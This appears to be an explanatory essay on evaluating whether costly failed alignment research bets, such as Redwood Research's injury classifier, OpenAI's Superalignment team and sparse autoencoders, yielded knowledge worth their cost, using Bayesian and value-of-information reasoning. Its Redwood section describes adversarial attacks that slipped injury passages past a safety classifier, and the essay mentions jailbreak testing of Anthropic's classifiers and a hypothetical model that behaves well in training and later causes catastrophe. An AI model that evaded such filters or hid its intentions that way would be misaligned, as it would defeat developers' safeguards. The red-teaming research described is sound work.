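# Judging whether expensive failed alignment research bets produced proportionate knowledge

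## What counts as a failed alignment research bet?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that their developers and users intend. Developers train a modern AI system on very large amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and what it learns is stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. A system can therefore behave well in every test and still do something its developers never wanted. Most everyday alignment work corrects a trained model by rewarding the answers people prefer. Other researchers try to understand a model's internal workings, supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, or prove mathematically that a system will stay within set bounds. Funders usually use the broader term "AI safety" to cover alignment research, tests for dangerous abilities, policy work and the training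 of new researchers.

An alignment research bet is a large commitment to one approach, made knowing that it may well fail, because nobody yet knows which approaches will hold up as AI systems grow more capable. A failed bet, in the broadest sense, is one that the people who ran it or paid for it later abandoned, cut short or judged disappointing. That definition is easy to apply, but it treats a method that researchers tested thoroughly and found inadequate the same as a program that lost its budget before the first experiment. A funder who wants to know what the money bought has to distinguish between these cases.

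### Who pays for alignment research

Funding for alignment research comes from philanthropies, governments and AI companies, but only the philanthropic part is reasonably well documented. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in mid-2026, the largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, a foundation funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, may go from $60 million to $350 million, though the compiler got the second figure by doubling the total for the first half of the year. The digest's entries total roughly $540 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Many entries are best guesses, some money is counted twice, and the totals cover all of AI safety, so the share for alignment research is smaller. Even so, funding has clearly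 grown since 2020. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that total spending on reducing AI risk that year was between $10 million and $50 million.

Governments began funding the field later. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to a single programme on AI with provable safety guarantees, according to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of the field's funding and publications, estimates that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, and also counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups. If philanthropic giving does triple in 2026, it may exceed government funding again.

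Spending inside the AI companies is the hardest part to estimate. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews technical AI safety every year, put the staff who adjust models after their main training at more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" across the industry in 2025. At an assumed cost of $500,000 per person, that would be $250 million a year before any computing power. Grant records include none of this spending. The genealogy found only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ whole teams in the field. Some companies also support outsiders in kind. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service.

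### Why failure alone settles little

The largest donor in the field, Coefficient Giving, expects many of its projects to fail. Karnofsky (2016) explained its approach in *Hits-based giving*, when it was called Open Philanthropy. Hits-based giving means funding many risky projects in the expectation that a few large successes will make up for the failures, much as a venture capitalist backs many start-ups for the sake of one that grows enormous. The funder compares projects by expected value, which is the good that each possible outcome would do, multiplied by its probability and added up. In Karnofsky's example, a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths is as promising as a $1 million grant with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500. The foundation was therefore open to work "more than 90% likely to fail",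 as long as the possible success was large enough.

Karnofsky used historical examples to argue that one success could make up for many failures. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick alone paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He admitted that survivorship bias might affect these examples, since nobody had counted the failed projects behind each success, but replied that each area had had few prominent philanthropists. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, wanted an actual count and offered $1,500 to anyone who would do it.

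Suppose a funder makes ten independent grants like the risky one in Karnofsky's example, each with a 10% chance of success. Even if the funder chose every grant well, the chance that all ten fail, at a total cost of $10 million, is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A single failure is even weaker evidence that the funder chose badly. Suppose an evaluator thinks a grant was equally likely to be sound, with a 10% chance of success, or hopeless, with none. After the grant fails, the probability that it was sound drops only from 50% to about 47%. Concluding from the failure that the funder blundered would be outcome bias, the error of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made.

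But the same arithmetic can excuse bad decisions, because the funder of a hopeless grant can always say that failure was part of the plan. Good contrarian bets are also hard to tell from careless ones, since both lack strong evidence, go against much expert opinion and rest on reasons that are hard to write down. Karnofsky anticipated this problem and conceded that a hits-based funder would run some real risk of being overconfident and underinformed, as well as looking it. He also declined to promise a full written justification for each grant, because he feared that staff would then pick projects that were easy to explain. That choice makes later review harder, because a reviewer can only judge a decision fairly from a record of what the funder knew at the time. The shorter record he did promise, covering the main pros and cons, the most important premises and the process followed, is about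 the least a reviewer could work with.

A failed bet does not automatically teach anything. In Karnofsky's example, the failed grant is worth exactly zero, and the case for making it holds even if nobody learns anything from it. A failed bet is worth more than zero if it leaves behind knowledge that improves later decisions. The purpose of a retrospective is to judge how much more, by reviewing, after the work has ended or changed course, what it cost, produced and taught.

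The foundation has since grown more careful. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, which draws on the 2016 essay, describes a portfolio in which some grants have no impact, many perform about as expected and a few do a disproportionate share of the good. Its staff suspect that their estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treat this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk work. They forecast each grant's odds of success, track the forecasts, and do not fund a project if they are unsure what success would look like. They also name disappointments: gene-drive technology against malaria that has yet to save lives, pandemic-preparedness advocacy after which most of the proposed government funding never came, and science projects that stalled or changed little. The page lists no alignment grants among its disappointments or its successes.

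### Four ways of falling short

A bet can fall short because its idea was wrong. The researchers built what they meant to build, compared it with a sensible alternative, and found that it did not do what they had hoped. This is a negative result in the strict sense if the test could have shown that the method or hypothesis worked. Other teams can use such a finding as a reason to try a different approach.

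Poor execution can produce the same disappointing results as a bad idea. A team may train its model on too little data, pick an unsuitable task, lose key staff halfway or leave a bug in its code. The idea then remains about as plausible as before, so the failure is uninformative about the idea, though it may still teach the team a good deal about running projects. Outsiders often struggle to tell bad execution from a bad idea, and the people best placed to know usually have a stake in the answer.

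Some projects end because they lose their money, computing power or staff while the research question is still open. This can happen when a company reassigns a team, a foundation changes its priorities or a leader resigns. Alignment research faces an unusual form of this risk, because much of its philanthropic money depends on how well the AI companies do. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Anthropic has now done so. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked funders to consider the opposite case, in which the leading companies lose 80% of their value within two years; one person he consulted put the odds somewhat above 10%. Such a crash could end good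 and bad projects alike, so the fact that a project ended would not be evidence about its ideas.

The last possibility is that the world changes and the work is no longer useful, because the systems it was meant for go out of use, someone else solves the problem, or the results would come too late. ARIA (2025) gave "shorter timelines to societal change from AI" as one reason its safety programme was turning towards cybersecurity. A change like that can make a sound idea useless even when the team is competent and well funded. A reviewer can fairly ask whether the change was foreseeable when the bet began.

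Real cases seldom fall under one heading. For example, weak early results make a funder impatient, the funder cuts the budget, and the closure is announced as a change of strategy. People also have an interest in which label is used, since blaming execution protects the idea and blaming events protects the team as well. A reviewer therefore needs to know more than the official reason for stopping, such as which tests the team had run by then and what the results were.

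Whether a line of work is still active is a poor guide to whether it failed. Arb Research keeps a "Graveyard" of inactive research agendas, but an agenda could end up there by any of the four routes. Its 2025 review listed 44 outputs in a single year for sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, although one of the leading teams was already moving away from that kind of work. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, also found failed bets hard to identify. He began a list of researchers to honour for ambitious safety projects that had not worked out, but gave it up because he felt unable to decide who belonged on it without a more thorough analysis.

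### What a bet uses up

Funders report costs in money, which can mislead. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* reports that a project at the nonprofit Redwood Research used a dozen researchers and thousands of dollars of computing power. The computing bill was trivial compared with the researchers' time. At a large AI company, computing power can matter more than researchers' time because it is scarce as well as expensive, and the company cannot use a safety team's share to train or sell its products.

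Calendar time should be counted separately from money, because a result that arrives after the decision it was meant to inform is of little use, even if it was cheap. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 1 programme solicitation call* (2025) set a deadline of 30 April 2025 for applications to a new machine-learning track. By the end of November, ARIA had changed direction. Seven months is short for a research programme but long enough for several generations of AI models to appear.

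A failed bet also uses up time that the same people could have spent on other work, and no budget shows what that work would have produced. Replying to Braun, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research judged that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model, had probably been "pretty bad for the AI safety field overall" because of what the people who worked on it could have done instead. He offered no calculation. Braun held nearly the opposite view, that people who took such risks deserve thanks even where nothing came of them, because the field's jobs and grants already discourage ambition. Agreeing on how much money was spent would not settle the dispute, which depends on what those researchers would have achieved elsewhere.

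### Five cases

Five alignment efforts show how differently these costs and failures can combine. Redwood's project used adversarial training, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a system fail and developers then train the system on those failures. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried this on a classifier, a program that sorts text, which was meant to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that worked on alignment theory long before the field had much money. Superalignment was a team inside OpenAI. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that researchers train to split a model's internal activity into separate, recognisable concepts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and six other colleagues, describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering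 to more practical problems.

| Case | Aim | Dates | Known cost | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood's injury classifier | A text filter that never lets an injury through | Paper May 2022, own review September 2022 | About a dozen researchers; thousands of dollars of computing power | Fell short when tested; idea or execution still open |
| ARIA's machine-learning track | Turn frontier AI into a general method for building systems with verifiable safety guarantees | First call spring 2025, change of direction November 2025 | £18m award planned; up to five teams funded for 3.5 months to write proposals | World changed and resources moved, before a full test |
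| MIRI's confidential program | New foundations for AI that its developers can understand and direct | 2017–2020 | At most MIRI's total spending, which its US tax filings show | Idea failed, in its leaders' own judgement |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | A way to control AI far abler than people, within four years | July 2023 – May 2024 | 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023: a promise, not a record of use | Resources withdrawn |
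| Sparse autoencoders | Break a model's internal activity into concepts that people can interpret | From 2023; Google DeepMind's team announced its new course in December 2025 | No single budget, as many labs and outside groups took part | Idea tested, with disappointing results on practical tasks; work continues elsewhere |

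## When does a failed project count against the idea behind it?

A failure counts against an idea only to the extent that the project would probably have succeeded if the idea were right. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows by how much. Suppose a funder gives a new alignment approach a 30% chance of working. A good test would succeed 80% of the time if the approach works and 5% of the time, through luck or error, if it does not. Before the test, the chance that the approach works but fails the test is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, and the chance that it does not work and fails the test is 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. If the test fails, the probability that the approach works drops to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.665), or about 8%.

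If the project is so rushed or so small that it would succeed only 20% of the time even if the approach works, the probability that the approach works and the project still fails rises to 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. After a failure, the revised probability that the approach works is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.665), or about 27%, so the funder has paid for a whole project and hardly changed its view. It would take about nine independent failures of this kind to lower the probability as far as one failure of the good test. Nine failed projects that share a bug or an undersized model provide evidence closer to that of a single failure.

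The funder could have worked this out before spending anything. The poor test had about a 90% chance of failing overall, so a failure could not be very informative. A success would have raised the probability that the idea was right to 63%. A hits-based funder might still back the poor test for that rare success.

The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which here is how many times more probable the failure is if the idea is wrong than if it is right. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75, for the good test and about 1.2 for the poor one. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron (2023), in *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, calculated this ratio for 169 results from randomised trials in six leading medical journals. None of the results showed a statistically significant benefit, and researchers usually treat such results as inconclusive.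 The ratio exceeded 10, a common threshold for strong evidence, in 69% of cases and exceeded 100 in 52%. In 9%, the data favoured the conclusion that the treatment worked. A finding of "no significant effect" could therefore be very strong evidence that a treatment did not work, or weak evidence either way.

Two of those trials had similar results but ratios of roughly 1 and 9.6, because one team had planned for a larger benefit than the other. A disappointing result is therefore much easier to interpret if the researchers wrote down beforehand how large an effect they expected. Prior beliefs matter too, since someone who starts out 90% sure that a treatment works should still give it a 47% chance of working after a failure with a ratio of 10.

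### Blaming the idea or the execution

In practice nobody knows whether a project was an 80% test or a 20% test, because no experiment tests an idea by itself. The result also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as that the model was large enough, the labels were accurate and the code worked as intended. When the experiment fails, the idea or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but the failure alone does not show which. This is called the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* classes it as "holist" underdetermination, because researchers can only test hypotheses in groups.

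Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes correct. In the nineteenth century, Uranus deviated from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, and the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unseen planet instead of the theory. Astronomers searched for it and found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Gershman (2019) recounts that Le Verrier died convinced that Vulcan existed, and that many astronomers reported seeing it. Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

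Given starting probabilities, Bayes' rule can calculate how much a failure should count against the idea and how much against its execution. Suppose a test succeeds 80% of the time if the idea is right and the team executes it well, and 5% of the time otherwise. The table shows how one failure would change the beliefs of people with different starting probabilities.

| Idea right, before | Execution sound, before | Idea right, after | Execution sound, after |
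|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 11% | 87% |
| 30% | 50% | 21% | 43% |
| 30% | 20% | 27% | 16% |
| 90% | 50% | 84% | 22% |

The row with a 20% chance of sound execution gives the same answer as the poor test above, because a good experiment that the team probably botched is a poor test. In the last row, someone who is nearly sure of the idea stays mostly confident and blames the execution. The calculation is valid, but an enthusiast and a sceptic can both follow it and reach opposite verdicts. Critics object that this approach only restates each side's starting beliefs without showing whose are justified. *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) offers a different Bayesian solution, on the grounds that the standard one begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution.

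A reviewer can make progress while that debate remains unsettled by collecting separate evidence about the execution. Someone can rerun the code, check a sample of the labels, or test whether the model learned its training examples. Le Verrier defended Newton's theory by proposing unseen planets, which was respectable because other astronomers could look for them. If a team blames its execution and nobody can check, the reviewer should give that explanation little weight.

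### What makes a test informative

Medical researchers have tried to spell out what a trial needs if its result is to be useful. Zarin, Goodman and Kimmelman introduced the term "uninformative trial" in 2019, for a study that is unlikely to produce meaningful evidence, and proposed five conditions for an informative one. Prowse, Brazzelli and colleagues (2026), in *International Stakeholder Guidance for Improving Informativeness of Randomized Clinical Trials*, define them as follows:

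- **Importance:** the answer should inform a significant scientific, medical or policy decision.
- **Design:** the method can produce reliable evidence on the question.
- **Feasibility:** the team has a realistic plan to recruit and keep enough participants.
- **Integrity:** the team runs and analyses the study soundly, in line with its design.
- **Reporting:** the findings come out promptly, completely and accurately.

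None of these conditions requires the treatment to work. *Scientific review of protocols to enhance informativeness of global health clinical trials* includes "the decision not to progress further" among the things an informative trial can support. But if a trial is uninformative, the funder may lose years and the chance to have run a better trial instead.

Many trials do not meet the conditions. Hutchinson, Moyer and colleagues (2022), in *The proportion of randomized controlled trials that inform clinical practice*, followed 125 trials in heart disease, diabetes and lung cancer that began in 2009 or 2010. They checked every condition except integrity, which they could not measure objectively, and only 26% of the trials passed. Half of the industry-sponsored trials passed, compared with 6% of the rest. Feasibility was the most common obstacle. At that stage 35 trials failed, 21 of them because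 they recruited less than 85% of their planned number of patients. The measures were rough. For example, a trial counted as important only if it appeared in a systematic review or similar document, and one large trial that changed medical practice failed the design check. But the trials that passed enrolled 67% of all the patients, so the waste was smaller than the count of trials suggests.

These results limit a more optimistic argument about failure. In *Why clinical translation cannot succeed without failure*, London and Kimmelman (2015) argued that the most valuable product of drug development is information about diseases and how drugs act on them. They were responding to the many commentators who see it as inefficient that about 90 of every 100 drugs entering clinical development never win approval. A trial of an Alzheimer's drug, for example, also tests the theory of the disease that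 led researchers to the drug. Early studies are small and cheap so that researchers can explore many drugs and doses, but this means many promising results are flukes that later trials have to weed out. Even a successful drug depends on failures, because doctors can know which doses and patients are right only if some trials tested ones that were not.

London and Kimmelman made this argument for well-designed studies. They excluded trials that recruit too few patients, have fatal design flaws or fail to guard against chance and bias, which they called "unmitigated failures". Their argument shows that failures can be valuable, but not how often they are. The 26% figure does not measure this either, because Hutchinson and colleagues left out drugs that never reached approval. London and Kimmelman also warned that it is hard to tell a bad study from a bad theory without seeing all the studies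 the theory inspired, including unpublished ones. That comparison is often impossible in alignment research, where a single team may run the only large test of an idea.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research's project of 2021–2022 is a good case for these methods because the team published both its results and its doubts about them. The team wanted a system that would read three sentences of a story and add a fourth without ever introducing an injury. Injury stood in for a catastrophe that a future AI system must never cause. The project's leader, Daniel Ziegler, told the podcast host Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that even a perfect way to judge an AI system's actions might be too expensive to use on every action after release. The system would then have to get almost everything right by itself, and the team hoped for "many nines of reliability",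 as in 99.999%.

One language model, the generator, proposed sentences, and a classifier estimated how likely each was to contain an injury. If the estimate was above a strict threshold, the system rejected the sentence and the generator tried again. Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on about 166,000 short passages that contractors had labelled. They then ran three rounds of adversarial training on injuries it had missed. Contractors wrote the first batch by hand, and GPT-3, a much larger language model, paraphrased those into thousands more. For the last batch, contractors rewrote passages that described injuries, using a tool that highlighted the most influential words and ranked possible replacements by how much each would lower the classifier's score.

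Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to fool the classifier. The average rose from 13 minutes to 26 for contractors with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 for those without it. The strict threshold barely affected the quality of the stories. Raters preferred filtered sentences to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. The filter rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, but the generator could produce another.

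Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary passages. Ziegler and colleagues sampled about 100,000 new passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The classifier without adversarial training and the final version each missed two of these. The test could hardly have shown an improvement, because the strict threshold had already removed nearly all the errors. Even a perfect classifier would only have reduced the misses from two to zero, and an unchanged classifier would miss none by luck about 14% of the time. The test was still useful because it would have revealed a serious loss of accuracy.

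The first announcement of the results also used a baseline that flattered the tool, which was labelling random passages. Finding a failure cost about $8 with the tool and about $10,000 with random labelling. A reader objected that contractors without the tool would also do far better than random sampling. The team then compared contractors with and without the tool, which produced the figures of 13 against 20 minutes and 26 against 44. With this baseline, the tool's advantage fell from about a thousandfold to less than twofold, at least for the mild failures that contractors were finding.

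Other follow-up work was more damaging. The classifier had learned little from its adversarial examples. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it passed more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although most of them described injuries. One team member used the tool for about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%, low enough for the passage to pass as harmless.

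In September 2022 the team published these findings and added a correction to its first post, which it said had been too positive. It also said it did not think it had demonstrated a negative result, because poor choices in the training process could explain the outcome.

### Was it a negative result?

The team is right about adversarial training in general but draws too weak a conclusion about the filter it built. The original target was a filter with no failures that anyone could find. A single glaring failure found after 40 minutes of searching proves that the filter missed this target, however good or bad the training was. The project therefore produced a negative result about one recipe: a small classifier, a few thousand hand-made attacks and very little retraining between them. That result is a strong reason not to use the recipe for a high-stakes system.

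The broader idea, that some form of adversarial training could make AI systems extremely reliable, came through almost untouched. The team had identified several faults that would probably have sunk the project even if the idea was sound:

- The classifier had only 304 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and it often failed to understand what was happening in a story.
- Contractors had instructions to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases. The classifier saw few examples of the worst failures.
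- The team updated the model only once while collecting attacks with its final tool, so contractors could reuse the same tricks. The classifier may have learned to recognise those tricks instead of injuries in general.
- The definition of injury was very broad. It covered anything at least as bad as a bruise, as well as illness, and contractors counted many ambiguous passages.

If these faults left the project with a 20% chance of success, its failure should lower confidence in the broader idea only from 30% to about 27%. The 20% is illustrative because nobody wrote down an estimate at the start. The team concluded that robustness in a difficult setting does not come easily to a project that makes many mistakes, a claim that falls between the narrow recipe and the broad idea in scope. That seems fair, though few people would have strongly doubted it beforehand.

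A list of faults that a team draws up after failing deserves some suspicion, because almost any team could write one. Redwood's explanation about the small model has the best support, since the team checked and found that the classifier mostly had not learned its adversarial examples. The other explanations are plausible, but nobody tested them by repeating the project with the faults corrected. When a reader asked why the work was stopping when the team had so many ideas for fixing it, Ziegler replied that the changes would basically mean starting again and that simpler tasks would teach the team faster. Moving on may well have been the right use of the team's time, but it left the reasons for the failure partly unknown.

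The team learned more about how to run this kind of research. Ziegler told Filan that the team should have used a narrow definition of injury to measure success and a wider one in training, which would have left a margin of safety. He also wanted tasks in which a system can only cause a catastrophe by doing something skilful. In the injury task, a model could fail by misunderstanding a sentence, and a larger model might avoid that mistake without anyone learning much about alignment. The team therefore moved to simple tasks that a computer could check, so that researchers no longer had to wait for human labels.

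Some lessons were more ordinary. The team meant to train its generator on a broad archive of fan fiction but accidentally sorted the stories alphabetically before taking a portion, so the generator was trained mostly on stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider. By the time anyone noticed, much of the later data depended on that generator, so the team left the mistake in place. The team also didn't check whether the classifier was learning from the attacks until after the paper. If it had checked earlier, it might have switched to a larger model before paying for more examples. These lessons are valuable for Redwood's next project, but most experienced machine-learning teams would already know them, so they add less to the field's knowledge than to Redwood's.

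### What later classifiers have shown

Classifier work in 2025 and 2026 suggests that the team was right not to give up on the broader idea. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in early 2025, screen both users' requests and the model's answers, mainly to block help with dangerous projects such as chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic trained them largely on examples that language models generated from written rules, including examples disguised with known attack methods. Outside testers then spent thousands of hours trying to get past them. Most failed to find a method that worked across a whole set of forbidden questions, though a few succeeded in a public trial. Later versions needed less computing power and refused fewer harmless requests.

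Anthropic's newer systems resisted attacks far better than Redwood's filter did. They also included several changes that Redwood's team had recommended, such as more capable models, a narrower definition of what to block, and repeated rounds of attack and repair. This makes the team's explanation for its failure more believable than it was in 2022. It does not confirm each part of that explanation, because Anthropic changed many things at once and did not set out to repeat Redwood's experiment.

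No one has reached the original target of a filter that never fails, either. The newer classifiers also address a somewhat different threat, which is people trying to extract dangerous information from a model. Redwood was mainly concerned with a future AI system that behaves well throughout training and then causes a catastrophe in a rare situation its developers never thought to test. Good results against human attackers are encouraging, but they don't show whether the same methods would catch such a system.

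## How can knowledge be weighed against what it cost?

Redwood's team learned several things from its failed classifier, but those lessons may not have been worth a dozen researchers' time. Knowledge is proportionate if its value roughly matches or exceeds its cost. Most of that value comes from the better decisions people make because of it. Decision analysts estimate this as the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before.

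The method dates from the 1960s. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (2000), a reprint of a 1961 book, set out to apply probability and utility theory to practical sampling problems, such as how much data to collect before making a choice. Ronald Howard wrote about the value of perfect information in 1966. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) credits him with defining it as the most a decision maker would pay to learn a fact before acting.

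### What a pilot study is worth

Suppose a funder must decide whether to continue with an alignment approach. Continuing costs $40 million, and the results will be worth $100 million if the approach works and nothing if it doesn't. The funder gives it a 50% chance of working. Continuing therefore brings either a gain of $60 million or a loss of $40 million, for an expected gain of 0.5 × $60 million − 0.5 × $40 million = $10 million. Stopping is worth zero, so without further information the funder should continue.

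Now suppose someone could tell the funder for certain whether the approach works. The gain from knowing is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). Akinlotan, Warne and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond expected values*, a paper on conservation decisions, give the formula as:

EVPI = Eₛ[maxₐ V(a, s)] − maxₐ Eₛ[V(a, s)]

V(a, s) is the value of taking action a when the true state of the world is s, and Eₛ is the average over possible states, weighted by their probabilities. The first term describes a funder who learns the truth and then picks the best action. The second describes a funder who has to pick first. In the example, an informed funder would gain $60 million half the time and stop the other half, for an average of $30 million. The funder could expect $10 million without learning the truth, so learning it is worth $20 million. No study of this approach can be worth more than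 that for this decision.

Real studies make mistakes. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) allows for this by averaging over the possible results of a study, x:

EVSI = Eₓ[maxₐ Eₛ|ₓ[V(a, s)]] − maxₐ Eₛ[V(a, s)]

The new term, Eₛ|ₓ, is an average weighted by the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives after result x. Suppose the funder can commission a pilot study that passes 80% of approaches that work and 10% of those that do not. The approach will pass 45% of the time (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1). After a pass, the chance that it works is 0.40 / 0.45, or 89%, and continuing is worth about $48.9 million. The approach will fail the pilot 55% of the time. The chance that it works then drops to 0.10 / 0.55, or 18%, and continuing would lose an average of $21.8 million, so the funder stops. With the pilot, the funder can expect 0.45 × 48.9, or $22 million, which is $12 million more than without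 it.

All of the $12 million comes from the failing result, because after a pass the funder does what it would have done anyway. A failure has a 55% chance of occurring and averts an expected loss of $21.8 million, which gives $12 million. A pilot that cost $8 million and failed was therefore proportionate, but one that cost $15 million was not a sensible purchase when the funder commissioned it, even though it would have given the same warning.

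A pilot is worth nothing if no result could change the decision. In this example, the funder should continue as long as the chance of success is above 40%, because 40% of $100 million equals the cost. With the poor test from the earlier Bayesian example, a failure would lower the chance only from 50% to about 46%. The funder would continue either way, so even a very cheap test of this kind would waste money.

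Sometimes a test is valuable because it might give an encouraging result. Akinlotan and colleagues describe managers who have 100 threatened frogs and might move half of them to a new site. The managers expect the population to grow to 135 if the site is free of disease and to shrink to 55 if it is not, and they think the two are equally likely. Without a test, they should leave the frogs where they are. An imperfect test for the disease is worth 10.4 frogs on average, but there is a 39.5% chance that it will come back positive and change nothing. Similarly, a failed test of an alignment approach changes nothing if nobody was going to expand the approach, and it is most valuable when it stops something expensive that was about to go ahead.

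### Soundness, worth and price

Reviewers can easily confuse three questions in a retrospective: whether the bet was sound when the funder made it, what the result turned out to be worth, and whether the funder could have bought the same knowledge for less.

Whether the bet was sound depends on the EVSI and the cost, using the odds as they stood at the time. To value the actual result, Akinlotan and colleagues use a different formula:

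VSIₓ = maxₐ Eₛ|ₓ[V(a, s)] − Eₛ|ₓ[V(a*, s)]

Here a* is the action the funder would have taken without the study. The formula compares a* with the best action now, and evaluates both using what the funder has learned. *Evaluating the relative contribution of data sources in a Bayesian analysis* (Parsons, Niu and Bao, 2020) separates the "prospective" from the "retrospective" value of data in much the same way. The two values are equal when averaged over all the results a study might have had, but they can differ greatly for any single result.

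| Pilot | Expected net value when commissioned | Net value once the result is known |
|---|---|---|
| $8m, fails | +$4m | +$13.8m |
| $8m, passes | +$4m | −$8m |
| $15m, fails | −$3m | +$6.8m |
| $15m, passes | −$3m | −$15m |

The funder was right to commission a pilot at $8 million and should not have bought one at $15 million, even though a pass makes the $8 million look wasted afterwards and a failure makes the $15 million look well spent.

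A pilot that was worth its cost may still not have been the best one available. Suppose a smaller pilot would have cost $2 million, passing 70% of approaches that work and 20% of those that do not. Its EVSI is $7 million, which leaves $5 million after costs, compared with $4 million for the $8 million pilot. The larger pilot would give better information, but the funder would pay $6 million more for an improvement worth $5 million. *Value of Information* (2017) calls the EVSI minus the cost the "expected net benefit of sampling", which statisticians use to choose the size of a study.

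Medical researchers have estimated the value of one very large trial. American doctors had been prescribing combined hormone pills to women after menopause, partly in the hope of preventing heart disease. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative trial, which cost $260 million, found that the pills instead raised the risk of heart disease, stroke and breast cancer. In *Economic return from the Women's Health Initiative estrogen plus progestin clinical trial* (2014), Joshua Roth and colleagues compared the next ten years with a simulation without the trial. They estimated that the trial led to 4.3 million fewer women taking the pills, 126,000 fewer cases of breast cancer and 263,000 more fractures. They put the net return at $37.1 billion (95% interval $23.1 billion to $51.2 billion), or about $140 per dollar spent.

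Fred Hutch's *Weighing value Womens Health Initiative hormone study* (2014) attributes $26.4 billion of the return to lower medical spending, mostly on the pills themselves, and $10.7 billion to better health. The total depends heavily on a simulation in which use of the pills followed its earlier trend for a decade. If another study would have shown the pills' risks a few years later, much of the return would disappear. One of the paper's co-authors also led the centre that coordinated the trial. Still, a return this large leaves plenty of room for error. The trial disappointed anyone who hoped the pills would protect the heart, but it was valuable because millions of women were taking them or would have started.

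### How knowing the result distorts a review

Reviewers have to judge what a funder believed before the result, but they already know the result. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments on this problem. Students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some groups' accounts ended with a sentence reporting one of the four as the true outcome. Students who read that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57% on average, compared with 34% among those who read no ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, many with false endings, and the reported outcome seemed more likely in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

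Asking people to ignore what they knew helped very little. When Fischhoff told new students to answer as if they had not read the ending, the average gap was still 9.2 points. The ending also affected which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution from early defeats. A reviewer who knows that a project failed may likewise notice every early warning and wonder how the team missed it.

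Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful study of 890 people in 2021 and two lower-profile attempts that failed, in 2024 and 2025. The evidence for a closely related bias about research findings is more consistent but rests on less data. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one replication, a successful study of 608 people.

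In the pilot example, even an average-sized hindsight effect would make the failure seem to have no value. A reviewer who remembers the starting chance of success as 39% instead of 50% will think the funder should have stopped anyway, because 39% is below the break-even point of 40%. The numbers in this example happen to be close together, but in general a result that seems obvious afterwards will seem less valuable than it was.

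Outcome bias is a separate problem, because it can affect people who know exactly what the odds were. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor had the same information in both cases. Across all pairs of cases that differed only in outcome, success raised the average rating by 0.70.

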